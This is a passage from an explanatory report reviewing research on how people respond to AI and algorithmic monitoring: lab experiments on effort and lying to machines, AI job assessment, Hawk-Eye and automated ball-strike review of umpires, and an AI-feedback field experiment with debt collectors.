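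Pride may also have contributed. Workers with a human grader averaged 4.41 on a five-point scale of how happy a high score made them, compared with 4.09 for those graded by ChatGPT. A person who cares less about impressing the grader has less reason to polish a caption. Almog and colleagues also cite an experiment by Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2023) in which replacing human co-workers with algorithms affected performance by reducing social pressure.

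Output fell under AI observation in the theme-park experiments but rose in the captioning experiment. Several differences might explain this. The theme-park students had just received automated feedback that they were doing badly, whereas the caption writers worked without interruption. The students took part for course credit or a small gift card, while the caption writers could more than triple their pay. Lengthening a caption is also easier than thinking of another roller coaster. And Schlund and Zitek finished their studies before ChatGPT came out, when few people had experience of an AI that could read and judge what they wrote. Given these differences, neither result supports a general rule that people work more, or less, when an AI observes them.

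### Lying to a machine

Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, had students in Zurich flip a coin ten times at home and report the results. The students earned 2 Swiss francs for each winning toss they reported, and nobody could check the reports. One group called an experimenter on Skype without video, and a second typed their results to an experimenter in a chat. A third group filled in a web form, and a fourth called an automated system that used recordings of the experimenters' voices.

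The researchers could not tell whether any one student had lied, but they could estimate how much lying each group had done. Half of all tosses should win. If m is the share of losing tosses that people report as wins, and nobody lies to their own disadvantage, the share of reported wins is

p = ½ + ½m, so m = 2p − 1.

Half of the tosses should win, so a group that reports 60% wins has misreported about 20% of its losses. Cohn and colleagues estimated that students misreported 7.6% of losing tosses when they called a person and 11.8% when they typed to one. The rate rose to 20.2% with the recorded voice and 23.4% with the web form. The voice made little difference, so the presence of a person seems to have kept students more honest.

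The pattern of lies suggests that students lied less to a person because they cared how they would look. An honest person has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more wins in ten tosses, so reporting that many looks suspicious. Only 8.4% of students who reported to a person claimed eight or more, compared with 20.9% of those who reported to a machine. Both groups reported a more believable six or seven wins about equally often. In a second experiment, students first reported ten tosses in the same way and then chose between the call and the web form for another ten. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form for each extra win they had reported in the first round, so people who were willing to lie seem to have preferred a machine.

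Neither machine was an AI, as the data come from 2013 and 2014. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite a more recent experiment by Biener and Waeber (2024) in which people were also more honest with a human than with a chatbot. But Cohn and colleagues mention two earlier studies, by Abeler and colleagues (2014) and by Conrads and Lotz (2015), that found no significant difference in honesty between reporting by telephone and by computer. In a related experiment on delegation, described in PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, people did not request significantly more cheating from machine agents than from human ones.

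Monitoring differs from these situations because the machine can detect a lie. Protte and Mir Djawadi added that possibility in an experiment with 170 students in Paderborn in December 2023. They adapted a game in which people privately roll a die and report the number, replacing the die with cards. Each student drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 from an urn and typed the number into a computer. One randomly chosen student per session won €15 times the reported number, after an audit. The researchers had secretly filled the urn almost entirely with 2s. All but one student drew a 2, so a higher report was a lie.

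The audit had two steps. A report of r had an r in 10 chance of a check against the actual card. If the check exposed a lie by someone who had drawn a 2, the chance of a penalty was (r − 2)/r, and the penalty cut the prize to €15. Multiplying the two chances gives an overall risk of (r − 2)/10. The winner's expected prize was therefore

15r − (r − 2)/10 × (15r − 15) euros.

The average payoff was €30 for an honest report, €51 for reporting a 4 and €60 for reporting a 6. Reporting a 6, the biggest lie, carried a 40% risk of receiving only half the honest prize, so a cautious cheat could reasonably settle for a 3 or a 4.

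For some students the auditor was the experimenter, who drew numbered balls from an urn. For others it was a computer algorithm that applied the same rules with the same odds. In each condition, some students knew the rules, while others knew only that a human or a machine would decide whether to check their card and whether to reduce their prize.

| Auditor and rules | Students | Honest | Reported 3, 4 or 5 | Reported 6 | Average overstatement among liars |
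|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, known rules | 48 | 52% | 35% | 13% | 2.26 |
| Machine, known rules | 41 | 51% | 39% | 10% | 2.40 |
| Human, secret rules | 43 | 60% | 19% | 21% | 3.06 |
| Machine, secret rules | 38 | 42% | 11% | 47% | 3.73 |

The share of students who lied did not differ significantly between the four groups. Liars overstated their number by more with the machine auditor than with the human one when the rules were secret (p = 0.044), but by about the same amount when they knew the rules.

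That last difference is based on 17 liars in one group and 22 in the other. Comparing only liars can also mislead if the auditor affects who decides to lie, though the difference remains when the honest students are included (p = 0.03). The difference between human and machine auditors was not significant when the results for known and secret rules were combined (p = 0.07). The effect of secrecy on people facing the machine is much more certain (p < 0.0001). Secrecy also made lies to the human auditor bigger, but by less.

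As Protte and Mir Djawadi had expected, the share of students who told the machine small lies fell under secret rules, from 39% to 11%. But the students who gave up small lies do not seem to have become honest. The honest share was lower under secret rules, at 42% compared with 51%, although that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that organisations will get more honest reports by hiding how their software detects fraud.

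Together with the coin-tossing results, this suggests that people who know the odds treat a lie as a bet and hardly care whether a person or a machine runs the audit. When they don't know the odds, they go by how lying would feel, and lying to a machine feels less bad. Protte and Mir Djawadi explain their findings in much the same way.

But the similar behaviour under known rules is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. In Protte and Mir Djawadi's regression, the difference in lying rates between the two auditors was 0.8 percentage points with a standard error of 10.6, which is compatible with a real difference of 20 points in either direction.

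The human auditor also had less contact with participants than the experimenter on the telephone in Zurich. Every student in Paderborn typed the report into a computer in a private cubicle, and only the winner was audited. A person who has to hear the lie may discourage lying more than one who might check it later. Protte and Mir Djawadi acknowledge that a human still looked at the winner's card in the machine groups. They also caution that the experiment called the machine an "algorithm", and that people might respond differently to something they think of as AI.

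A few experiments have compared machine observers with no observer. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite two in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital avatar than when alone, if it seemed aware of them, even though it could not intervene. Cohn and colleagues cite a third, by Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in which a humanoid robot reduced cheating about as much as a human observer did. So a machine can reduce cheating, particularly if, unlike a web form, it seems to notice what people do.

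### Describing oneself to an algorithm

A job applicant can adapt to an AI assessor without lying outright. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran twelve studies with 13,342 people, mostly about applying for jobs or university places. People consistently presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them.

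The most convincing studies offered a real reward. In one, 1,789 online workers applied to join an exclusive pool of research participants by ranking eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, according to how well each described them. The ranks of the analytical attributes could add up to between 10 (most analytical) and 26 (least analytical). The median total was 16 among workers who expected an algorithm to assess their ranking and 18 among those who expected a person to.

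The result held in three more experiments with the same task. The effect was small each time, and the assessor accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in people's rankings. Differences were often larger when people rated how they would approach a task, but they gave up nothing by choosing one rating over another.

Goergen and colleagues also measured how people describe themselves when nobody is assessing them. On a seven-point scale, the average self-rating for analytical thinking was 5.42 with no assessment, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. People therefore adjusted their answers for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. This makes it unlikely that people are more candid with an AI than with a human, although the unassessed answers may also be inaccurate, since people may flatter themselves in any questionnaire.

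Some participants answered once for an AI assessor and once for a human one, so Goergen and colleagues could estimate the effect on hiring. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be accepted with the AI assessor but not with the human. Part of that figure is probably noise, because people rarely give identical answers to the same questions days apart, and some would cross the cutoff even if the assessor stayed the same.

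The cause seems to be a belief that AI puts more weight on analytical qualities than humans do. In one study, people rated an AI's emphasis on these qualities at 5.8 out of 7 and a human's at 4.2, and those who held the belief more strongly adjusted more. To try to change the belief, Goergen and colleagues asked one group to write down reasons their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. That group ranked the attributes much as people did for a human assessor.

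Another group had to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. Its members presented themselves as even more intuitive than people assessed by a human did. They may have taken the instruction as a hint about the scoring. If so, the experiment shows how easily applicants follow hints about what the assessor wants, whatever they believe about AI in general.

A trial listed in a public registry could help separate the effect of being evaluated by a machine from the effect of the standards people expect it to apply. *The Effect of AI vs Human Monitoring on Intrinsic Motivation* describes a plan to ask volunteers to write fundraising messages and randomly assign them to evaluation by AI or by humans. In an additional condition, the AI evaluator applies human criteria. If volunteers wrote for that evaluator as they would for a human, their assumptions about AI's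 standards would more likely explain any difference between the original AI and human conditions. If they still wrote differently, something about having a machine as the audience would itself matter.

Human involvement weakened the effect in Goergen and colleagues' last study. When an algorithm handled the early stages and a person made the final decision, applicants' self-presentation fell between the results for an algorithm alone and a person alone. Of the personal characteristics tested, only age clearly made a difference, with the effect stronger in younger people and no longer detectable from about age 62. Knowing more about AI did not noticeably reduce the effect.

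Evidence from real hiring is more limited. Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event-planning jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, one with an AI assessor and one with a human, and asked applicants how analytical they were. Applicants rated themselves 4.4 out of 7 on average for the AI-assessed job and 4.0 for the human-assessed one (p = 0.042). The researchers could only alternate batches of invitations between the two jobs, so they could not guarantee that the groups were comparable. In a separate survey, 1,421 applicants who had completed a company's game-based assessment reported to what extent they thought an algorithm was judging them and how much they had adjusted their behaviour. The two answers were only weakly related.

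In the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), de Bellis summarised the research by saying, "We become what we believe AI wants to see." This overstates a shift of one or two points on a scale from 10 to 26. Small shifts can still change who gets a job when many applicants are close to the cut-off, and the errors would systematically favour people who guess that an AI prefers analysts. Applicants who guess wrong could also hurt their own chances, as an AI system does not have to prefer analytical people.

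The same research may be relevant to the captioning experiment. In an exploratory analysis, Goergen and colleagues found that people who expected an AI assessor also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less inclined to put in effort. They also gave less weight to ethical and social considerations. These self-descriptions don't measure actual effort, but they would make sense if people think a machine can't tell how hard someone has tried or doesn't care.

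### What short tasks with strangers leave out

These experiments were short. The theme-park students worked alone for five minutes, and even the caption writers took only about 75 minutes on average. A call-centre agent works under the same system for months, long enough for the novelty to wear off or for resentment to build up, and also learns how the scoring works. The caption writers competed against everyone else's captions, so they could not find out after each one whether it had won, and the job applicants had only their assumptions about AI to go on. People who receive a score every day can replace such assumptions with experience. They might stop padding their work or describing themselves as analytical if they found that it didn't help, or they might switch to tricks that did.

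The research assistants, graduate students and experimenters who served as human observers were also strangers to the people they observed and had no power over their careers. The experiments therefore could not measure the damage to existing trust that Frey described. They also compared AI with a fairly neutral person, whereas an employee might prefer software to a strict supervisor who has disliked them for years. The effects in a particular workplace may therefore be larger or smaller than those in the experiments.

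Participants in these experiments had little at stake and could not leave for another employer. Schlund and Zitek asked people whether they would quit an imaginary job, but experiments this short cannot show who actually resigns. If the workers who most dislike AI monitoring leave, or if people willing to cheat seek out jobs where software does the checking, monitoring could affect a company's workforce quite differently from how it affects any one worker.

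The tasks also provide very little evidence about judgement. Listing attractions, writing captions and describing one's own personality have no correct answers, so accuracy could not be measured. The coin tosses and cards had correct answers, but participants already knew them and only had to decide whether to tell the truth.

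## Tennis and baseball umpires under automated review

An umpire's call is either right or wrong, unlike a caption or an idea for a theme park. The umpires are professionals working matches whose results count. In tennis and baseball, cameras record where the ball went even when nobody disputes the call. Both sports introduced binding review on a known date, so researchers can compare umpires' calls before and after.

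Few other jobs are as easy to study as line judging. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, the latest version of their tennis study, that bail hearings are much harder. Nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court, and the judge may know something that an algorithm does not. A line judge has no private information that could change whether a ball was in or out.

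### Hawk-Eye and the challenge rule

At the 2004 US Open, Serena Williams lost to Jennifer Capriati after several disputed calls in the final set. The match helped bring in Hawk-Eye, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024). Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras around the court to reconstruct the ball's path and where it landed. Its makers report an average error of 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of the width of a tennis ball.

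The men's professional tour first used Hawk-Eye to review calls in March 2006, at a tournament in Key Biscayne, Florida. Line judges still made the initial calls, and the chair umpire could overrule them, but players could now challenge a call. A large screen then showed the players, officials and crowd where the ball had landed. If Hawk-Eye's result contradicted the call, the result replaced it. Players had two or three challenges per set and kept any that succeeded. Because players very rarely ran out, officials almost always worked under the threat of a challenge.

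Some tournaments recorded matches with Hawk-Eye before they let players challenge calls. Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's singles matches from seven of those tournaments with 589 matches from 28 tournaments that used review. Officials in the earlier matches were already monitored, because television commentators could use Hawk-Eye replays to expose their mistakes. The study therefore measures what happened when Hawk-Eye, which had previously only recorded officials, could also overrule them during the match.

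The recordings show where each ball landed but not what the official called, so the researchers inferred the calls from what happened next. If a ball landed out and the players hit at least three more shots, the official must have let play continue. If every shot in a rally landed in and the last player to hit the ball lost the point, someone must have wrongly called that player's shot out. For tournaments with review, the researchers also assigned recorded challenges to points to recover calls that Hawk-Eye had reversed. They checked these assignments against video of 43 matches and found that 4.9% of challenges were assigned to the wrong point.

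### Fewer wrong "out" calls, more wrong "in" calls

The table shows mistakes per 100 balls that landed within 100 mm of a line.

| | Out, called in | In, called out | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| With review, officials' own calls | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| With review, after corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

About a third of the errors disappeared, mostly because Hawk-Eye corrected them. Players' challenges corrected only about 28% of the officials' mistakes. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight that the study was about how good umpires are, and that "final decisions are way better".

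The officials' own accuracy improved less, if at all. After adjusting for differences in ball speed, the score and the stage of the tournament, Almog and colleagues estimate that the mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, or about 8%. The standard error is 0.8 points, so the fall could be due to chance. Accounts of the 2024 version of the study presented the 8% as a real improvement, but the latest version concludes only that there is no evidence that accuracy declined. That is still useful because officials could have relaxed and left Hawk-Eye to fix their mistakes.

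The kind of mistake changed much more. Among balls that landed out by less than 20 mm, the share that officials wrongly called in rose by 34%, from about 25.0% to 33.5%. After adjusting for the same differences, the rise was 8.6 points. Wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points among balls that landed in by less than 20 mm, and by 7.7 points among those that landed in by 20 to 40 mm. The difference between the change outside the line and the average change inside it was 14.5 points (p = 0.034).

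A rough signal detection analysis of the counts behind the table, using the formulas given earlier, shows that officials' sensitivity rose from about 2.19 to 2.30 under review. Their criterion moved from −0.06 to +0.04, which means they went from leaning slightly towards calling balls out to leaning slightly towards calling them in. The rise in sensitivity is small enough to be chance, even if every call is treated as independent of the others. The change in the criterion is harder to dismiss as chance.

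Something other than review could have caused the shift, because almost all the tournaments without review were earlier and tennis did not choose at random where to introduce it. The data do not identify individual officials, so the researchers could not compare the same people with and without review. A leading tennis official of the time told them that training, assessment, the pool of umpires and the instructions to line judges had not changed substantially. When they compared only tournaments that appeared both with and without review, the 14.5-point difference shrank to 10.2. With only 17 tournaments in that comparison, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.152).

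Under review, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, or 23%, for serves within 20 mm of a line. For other shots within 100 mm, it fell by 2.3 points, although the evidence for that fall is weaker. Serves were faster, averaging 150 km/h compared with 83 km/h for other shots, but line judges know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land. One possible explanation is that officials were already concentrating as hard as they could on serves, so the threat of review changed whether they tended to call the closest ones in or out but could not help them see better. On other shots, which were slower and less predictable, they may still have been able to improve by paying more attention.

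### Why a wrong "out" became the worse mistake

The two mistakes have different remedies. If an official lets play continue after a ball has landed out and a player challenges successfully, the challenger normally wins the point. A wrong "out" call stops the rally, which cannot be resumed from where it was. If Hawk-Eye then shows that the ball was in, the chair umpire has to judge whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, and either award the point or order a replay. The players can dispute that decision too, in front of a crowd that has just seen the officials get the first call wrong.

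A wish to avoid being overruled would not alone explain the shift. In the study, players got 33.8% of wrong "in" calls overturned, but only 21.6% of wrong "out" calls. An official who had disliked both errors equally and wanted as few reversals as possible would therefore have started to call more doubtful balls out. Such an official would call more of them in only if having an "out" call reversed were at least 1.6 times as unpleasant as having an "in" call reversed.

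Officials' behaviour after reversals fits this explanation. They became more likely to call close balls in for the rest of the match after an "out" call was reversed, and less likely to after an "in" call was reversed. Each additional reversal of an "out" call moved later calls by 8.9 points more than each additional reversal of an "in" call (p = 0.032). The shift towards "in" was 11.5 points larger after an "out" call was reversed than after one was challenged and upheld (p = 0.004). However, players chose when to challenge, so matches with many reversals may have differed from others in ways that also affected the calls.

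Learning could also explain the change in officials' errors. Before review, officials made about one and a half times as many wrong "out" calls as wrong "in" calls, which Almog and colleagues note fits research on how people perceive moving objects. With review, the two errors became almost equally common. An official who saw on the big screen that many balls called "out" had been in might have corrected the bias without fearing an argument. The shift also seems to have built up gradually, as learning would. The stronger reaction to reversed "out" calls favours the explanation based on disputes, but both could easily have contributed.

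Earlier versions of the study estimated how much more umpires cared about wrongly calling a ball out once their calls were subject to review. The original 2024 version concluded that they cared twice as much. A later revision put the increase at 37%, the figure used earlier to show how an umpire's threshold moves. The November 2026 version gives no such estimate.

The estimates came from the attention model described earlier. If the price of attention stays the same, the model makes the cost of a wrong "out" proportional to ln R, where R = P(in | called in) / P(in | called out). For all balls within 100 mm, the counts in the latest version give

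no review: R = 0.892/0.172 = 5.18, and ln R = 1.64

review: R = 0.883/0.134 = 6.60, and ln R = 1.89

On this rough calculation, officials' aversion to wrong "out" calls rose by about 15%, while their aversion to wrong "in" calls barely changed. The estimates all point in the same direction, but they range from 15% to 100% depending on the version of the study and the details of the calculation. The method also attributes every improvement to a stronger aversion to being wrong, even if officials simply learned to see close balls better.

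The change in officials' calls also affects how much Hawk-Eye is worth, which a buyer would miss by testing the system only on calls made before it was introduced. If both kinds of error do equal harm and corrections do none, Almog and colleagues calculate that the change justifies spending about 32% more on Hawk-Eye than if officials had not changed their calls. If an uncorrected wrong "in" did more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out", the same change would make Hawk-Eye worth less.

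### Baseball changes its strike zone and its umpiring together

When a baseball batter does not swing, the umpire behind home plate judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate. The umpire calls a strike if it did and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

Major League Baseball introduced its Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) challenge system in 2026 and had tested it in the minor leagues since 2022 (*Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System*, 2026). The system uses the same Hawk-Eye tracking that supplies the league's statistics, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*. The umpire still calls every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call by tapping their helmet or cap. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when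 the system upholds the umpire's call.

In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,114,256 pitches that umpires called between 2015 and August 2026. They also had records of 8,447 challenges from the 2026 season, about four per game, of which 53.6% led to a reversal. The figure for the whole season was 54%, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Players challenge the calls they think are mistakes, so these figures do not mean that umpires got half of their close calls wrong. Catchers were far more successful with their challenges than batters, according to The Canadian Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026).

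The league changed the official strike zone at the same time. The ABS zone is a flat rectangle at the middle of the plate, 17 inches wide, with its bottom at 27% of the batter's height and its top at 53.5%. The rulebook previously described a three-dimensional zone whose height depended on the batter's stance. The published data now give each pitch's location at the middle of the plate instead of at the front. Anyone comparing raw figures from 2025 and 2026 could therefore mistake a change in measurement for a change in the umpires' conduct. Umpire Scorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes* (2026), which explains how that website grades umpires, treats the new system as a formal redefinition of a strike. The website uses the new zone for 2026 but keeps the previous method for earlier grades, so its accuracy figures for the two periods measure different things.

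Lee and colleagues dealt with this by measuring all twelve seasons with one ruler. They used the speed and acceleration of each older pitch to calculate where it had crossed the middle of the plate. They then took the 2026 zone as a fixed reference and measured how far each pitch had passed inside or outside its nearest edge, while adjusting for differences between that reference and the official zone of the time. For each edge, they fitted the curve

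P(strike) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + α)/σ)),

leaving out the adjustments for simplicity. Here d is the distance inside the reference edge, in inches. The number α shows how far outside that edge the umpires' own boundary lies, since a pitch at d = −α has an even chance of being called a strike. The number σ shows how blurred their boundary is. With a σ of 1 inch, umpires call a strike 73% of the time when a pitch is an inch inside their own boundary and 27% of the time when it is an inch outside. A change in α is therefore a change in criterion, and a fall in σ is a rise in sensitivity.

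The boundary and the blur had both been changing for years, so the researchers compared 2026 with a forecast based on the trend from 2015 to 2025. Umpires' boundary moved inwards more than predicted at every edge except the top, especially at the bottom of the zone and on the side away from the batter. The blur stayed on its trend at every edge. For the most common type of fastball, σ was 0.82 inches in 2026, compared with an average of 1.00 in the previous eleven seasons. Umpires were already becoming more consistent before 2026, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made that improvement look like an effect of automated review.

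The errors also show that umpires mainly moved the boundary of the strike zone they call. The table gives error rates for pitches within three inches of an edge, measured against the 2026 zone.

| Pitch | Outside, called a strike: 2015–25 | 2026 | Inside, called a ball: 2015–25 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% | 25.0% | 15.3% | 15.4% |
| Curveball | 43.5% | 29.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |
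| Changeup | 40.8% | 20.2% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

Wrong strike calls became much rarer, while wrong ball calls stayed about as common or, for changeups, became more common. If umpires had started to see pitches more clearly, both kinds of error should have fallen. The drop in wrong strike calls partly reflects the strike zone used to measure errors, which nobody had asked umpires to apply before 2026.

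By measuring against a fixed standard, Lee and colleagues can show that umpires' boundary moved, but not why. A conscientious umpire would have adopted the new zone even if players had no right to challenge. The new zone and the right to challenge took effect for every umpire at the same time, so no group worked under the new zone without the threat of reversal. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the shift as a departure from the earlier trend and do not claim that review caused it.

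Comparisons within a game can better separate the effect of possible challenges from the effect of the rule, because the official strike zone is the same throughout. *Avoiding Being Caught*, a 2026 baseball study by Michopoulos and colleagues, cited by Almog and colleagues, found that umpires' thresholds can shift during a game when the pressure from possible challenges is uneven. This supports the idea that umpires respond to the threat of reversal as well as to the wording of the rule.

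### How long a correction lasts

Lee and colleagues also examined what umpires did after the system reversed one of their calls. They compared reversed calls with upheld ones, because the umpire had just faced a challenge in both cases. When the system changed a ball to a strike, the boundary of the umpire's strike zone moved outwards for the rest of the game, as it should if the umpire had been too strict (p = 0.014). When the system changed a strike to a ball, the boundary seemed to move inwards, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.145). The adjustment was mostly limited to the edge where the mistake had happened, so an umpire who had misjudged a low pitch did not noticeably change calls on high ones.

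By the umpire's next game, before any new reversal, neither adjustment was still detectable. The boundary also did not become consistently sharper after a correction, even within the same game. Umpires therefore seem to respond to a reversal by leaning the other way for a few innings. These results don't suggest that umpires see better after one public correction, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect, and many small corrections over a season could add up to the larger shift.

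Umpires get few of these corrections, partly because players leave many mistakes unchallenged. When the umpire wrongly ruled against the batter by one to three inches, batters with a challenge left used it only about 19% to 30% of the time. Pitchers and catchers challenged about 31% to 65% of such mistakes against them. Players decide within moments, without seeing the exact measurement. They may also save a challenge for later, although teams with one challenge left behaved much like teams with two.

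### Habits and favourites

Umpires have long called the same pitch differently depending on the count of balls and strikes. They call the widest strike zone when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and the narrowest when the batter has no balls and two strikes. In both cases the umpire avoids the call that would end the batter's turn. Lee and colleagues found that in 2026 the boundary of the called zone moved inwards in all four of the counts they highlight, but the counts kept the same order from widest zone to narrowest. The shift brought umpires closer to the official zone with three balls and no strikes, but with no balls and two strikes it could further shrink a zone that was already too small.

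Umpires' favouritism towards stars declined in 2026, more clearly for batters than for pitchers. Before then, batters with several All-Star selections, an honour for the season's best players, generally faced a smaller strike zone than batters with none, and successful pitchers tended to benefit from a larger one. Automated review could have this effect because it takes no account of reputation, and an unknown batter can appeal to it as easily as a famous one. But the whole zone also shrank in 2026, and the study cannot establish whether the threat of challenges, the new definition of the zone or something else narrowed these gaps.

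Baseball had monitored its umpires before with QuesTec, a camera system that could not reverse a call during the game. According to Lee and colleagues, Bradbury found some evidence in a 2019 study that umpires shirked less under QuesTec, but stressed that the umpires were also responding to existing instructions from the league. Monitoring and league instructions have therefore coincided twice in baseball, which makes their effects hard to separate. The same problem will probably arise in other workplaces, because employers often announce new standards when they install monitoring.

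In football, human video assistant referees watch replays and advise the referee on the field. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which video review reduced referees' bias towards the home team but did not eliminate it. Since bias also declined under human review, some of the changes in baseball may come from being checked at all, rather than from being checked by a machine.

Neither the tennis study nor the baseball study can show whether umpires react to algorithmic review in particular or to review in general. Almog and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their tennis study. Tennis had human review on clay courts, where the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to review calls at the time. Players could ask the chair umpire to inspect the ball's mark, and the umpire could change the call. But the study excluded clay tournaments, partly because its data do not show which calls umpires changed after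 looking at a mark. A league could test part of the question by varying what umpires believe about who checks disputed calls, much as the laboratory experiments did.

### Beyond the stadium

Umpires are unusual because they are corrected in public. A call-centre agent usually learns of a low score in private, whereas an umpire's mistake appears on a giant screen. Almog and colleagues suggest that this publicity may have discouraged officials from relying on Hawk-Eye as a safety net, while also making them more anxious about disputes. If software corrected workers' decisions privately, mistakes would harm their image much less, so they would be more tempted to relax. This cannot be tested with the tennis data, because officials faced the crowd in every reviewed match.

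Public correction may also harm the umpires themselves. Almog told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that review is good "if all you care about is improving performance", but that its effect on the human's welfare is "still an open question". Neither study recorded how officials felt or whether any of them quit. If the officials who most hated public correction quit, data on those who stayed would understate its effects.

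Some tournaments have since replaced line judges with the machine that used to check them. The same magazine reports that Hawk-Eye has replaced between 190 and 200 line judges at the US Open, depending on the stage of the tournament. City St George's' *you still cannot be serious!* reports that 80 former line judges stayed on at Wimbledon as assistants but no longer made calls. The arrangement in the 2006–2008 data, in which a machine checked human officials, thus lasted only until the machine could do the job alone. Employers who now use AI to check human decisions may likewise replace the workers before anyone has measured how checking affected them.

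Hawk-Eye is also nearly always right, so officials had little reason to dispute it. Workers under a less reliable system can blame the system for a reversal, sometimes correctly. They might then ignore its corrections, or learn to make whichever decision it is least likely to reverse, even when they know that decision is wrong. An employer that judged workers by how often the system overruled them would reward them for making those safer decisions.

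Tallarita (2026), in *Calling Balls and Strikes*, argues that deciding what counts as a strike is a matter of interpretation, shaped by shared practices and unwritten principles as well as by rules. The history of the ABS zone supports this. According to research by Wang and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, early versions followed the rulebook's three-dimensional zone more closely and produced calls that players found unfamiliar. The league then adjusted the zone to fit established practice better, so umpires are now measured against a standard that their own habits helped to set.

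Tennis doesn't have this difficulty, because a ball either touches the line or misses it. Most monitored work is much more like baseball, or has no independent measure of the truth, as with the scoring of empathy in call centres.

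## Field experiments, platform records and surveys from monitored workplaces

Debt collectors are easier to judge than agents whose job calls for empathy, because a firm can count the money they bring in. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, studied 265 collectors at a large financial company in Asia, which the paper calls Omega Corp. The collectors phoned borrowers who were more than 15 days behind on loans, typically of about $2,000 for things like phones and furniture. Managers from a quality-control department had always listened to some of these calls and told employees how to improve. Omega Corp wanted to know whether an AI system would give better feedback, and what would happen if employees knew where the feedback came from.

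### Separating the feedback from its label

The AI system transcribed the calls, compared what employees said with examples of good practice, and picked out mistakes such as giving vague information or insulting the borrower. It then suggested better wording for each mistake. The managers did the same job by listening to the calls. In both cases, the employee received a daily email that highlighted the mistakes and suggested alternatives. The email gave its source as either a manager or "the AI feedback system".

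The company randomly chose whether an AI or a manager wrote each employee's feedback, and separately randomized which of the two it named as the source. It therefore misled about half of the employees, telling some that a manager had written the AI's feedback and others that the AI had written a manager's. The managers did not know which name their feedback would carry, so they could not put less work into emails that would be credited to the AI.

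The experiment lasted a month. Every employee made 100 calls a day to a random list of borrowers, and the AI or manager assessed five of the calls. The AI could have assessed them all, but the company limited it to the same number as the managers so that the experiment would compare the quality of feedback, not the amount of monitoring. The table shows how much the average employee collected per day in local currency (about seven units to the dollar), with the improvement since the previous month in brackets.

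| | Told that AI wrote the feedback | Told that a manager wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the feedback | 11,212 (+1,811) | 11,882 (+2,317) |
| A manager wrote the feedback | 9,994 (+380) | 10,489 (+910) |

Employees who received the AI's feedback collected 12.9% more than those who received a manager's (the deployment effect). Employees who were told that their feedback came from AI collected 5.4% less than those who were told it came from a manager (the disclosure effect). The AI label reduced employees' improvement by about 510 units when it was true and 530 when it was false, so the two effects add together.

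Openly replacing managers' feedback with the AI's would have raised a company's collections by 6.9%, from 10,489 to 11,212, compared with 13.3% if the company had hidden the change. Tong and colleagues estimate that disclosure cancels 43% to 48% of the value of AI feedback. Using improvements since the previous month gives a lower figure, about 37%, because the groups did not start from exactly the same level.

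### Why the feedback helped and the label hurt

The AI's emails listed about 24 mistakes each, compared with 11 in the managers' emails, and included more suggestions for correcting each one. Employees who received the longer lists also collected more money, so at least some of the extra advice must have been useful. The length of the lists alone wouldn't show this, because a program could also produce a long list by flagging trivial mistakes.

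Knowing that feedback came from AI seems to have made employees learn less from it. By the fourth week, employees who received AI feedback but thought a manager had written it had eliminated about 18 of their first-week mistakes, while those who knew it came from AI had eliminated about 14.

Tong and colleagues attribute this to a bias against algorithms, because employees trusted feedback less when it carried the AI label even though the AI's feedback was better. Their survey results suggest giving more weight to employees' fear of losing their jobs to AI. The label raised this fear by about 2.5 points, but lowered trust in the feedback by only about 0.8 points. Receiving feedback that an AI had written raised trust by about 4.7 points on the same scale as the 0.8-point drop, so employees could evidently recognise good advice however it was labelled. The experiment did not vary trust or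 fear directly, so it cannot establish how much each contributed to the loss.

If fear was the main cause, calling the reaction a bias is unfair to the employees. Omega Corp was using the system to train employees, not replace them, but they had no way to be sure that this would last. Tong and colleagues cite a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering replacing human agents with AI.

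In the experiments on imaginary jobs, people expected to mind an algorithm no more than a person if the monitoring was only meant to help them improve. At Omega Corp, the AI label still lowered performance, even though the feedback was meant for training and the managers who gave it had no say over promotions or dismissals. The same doubt may explain the difference, since these employees were on probation in real jobs and may not have trusted the company to use what the AI learned only for training.

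### Limits of the Omega experiment

Everyone in the experiment was monitored, so the experiment cannot show whether AI monitoring is better than no monitoring. It also measured only the money collected, not how the borrowers fared, so an employee who learned to press harder on borrowers who could not afford to pay would have looked like a success. The AI counted insults as mistakes, so its feedback may have made the calls more civil, but the paper does not report complaints from borrowers.

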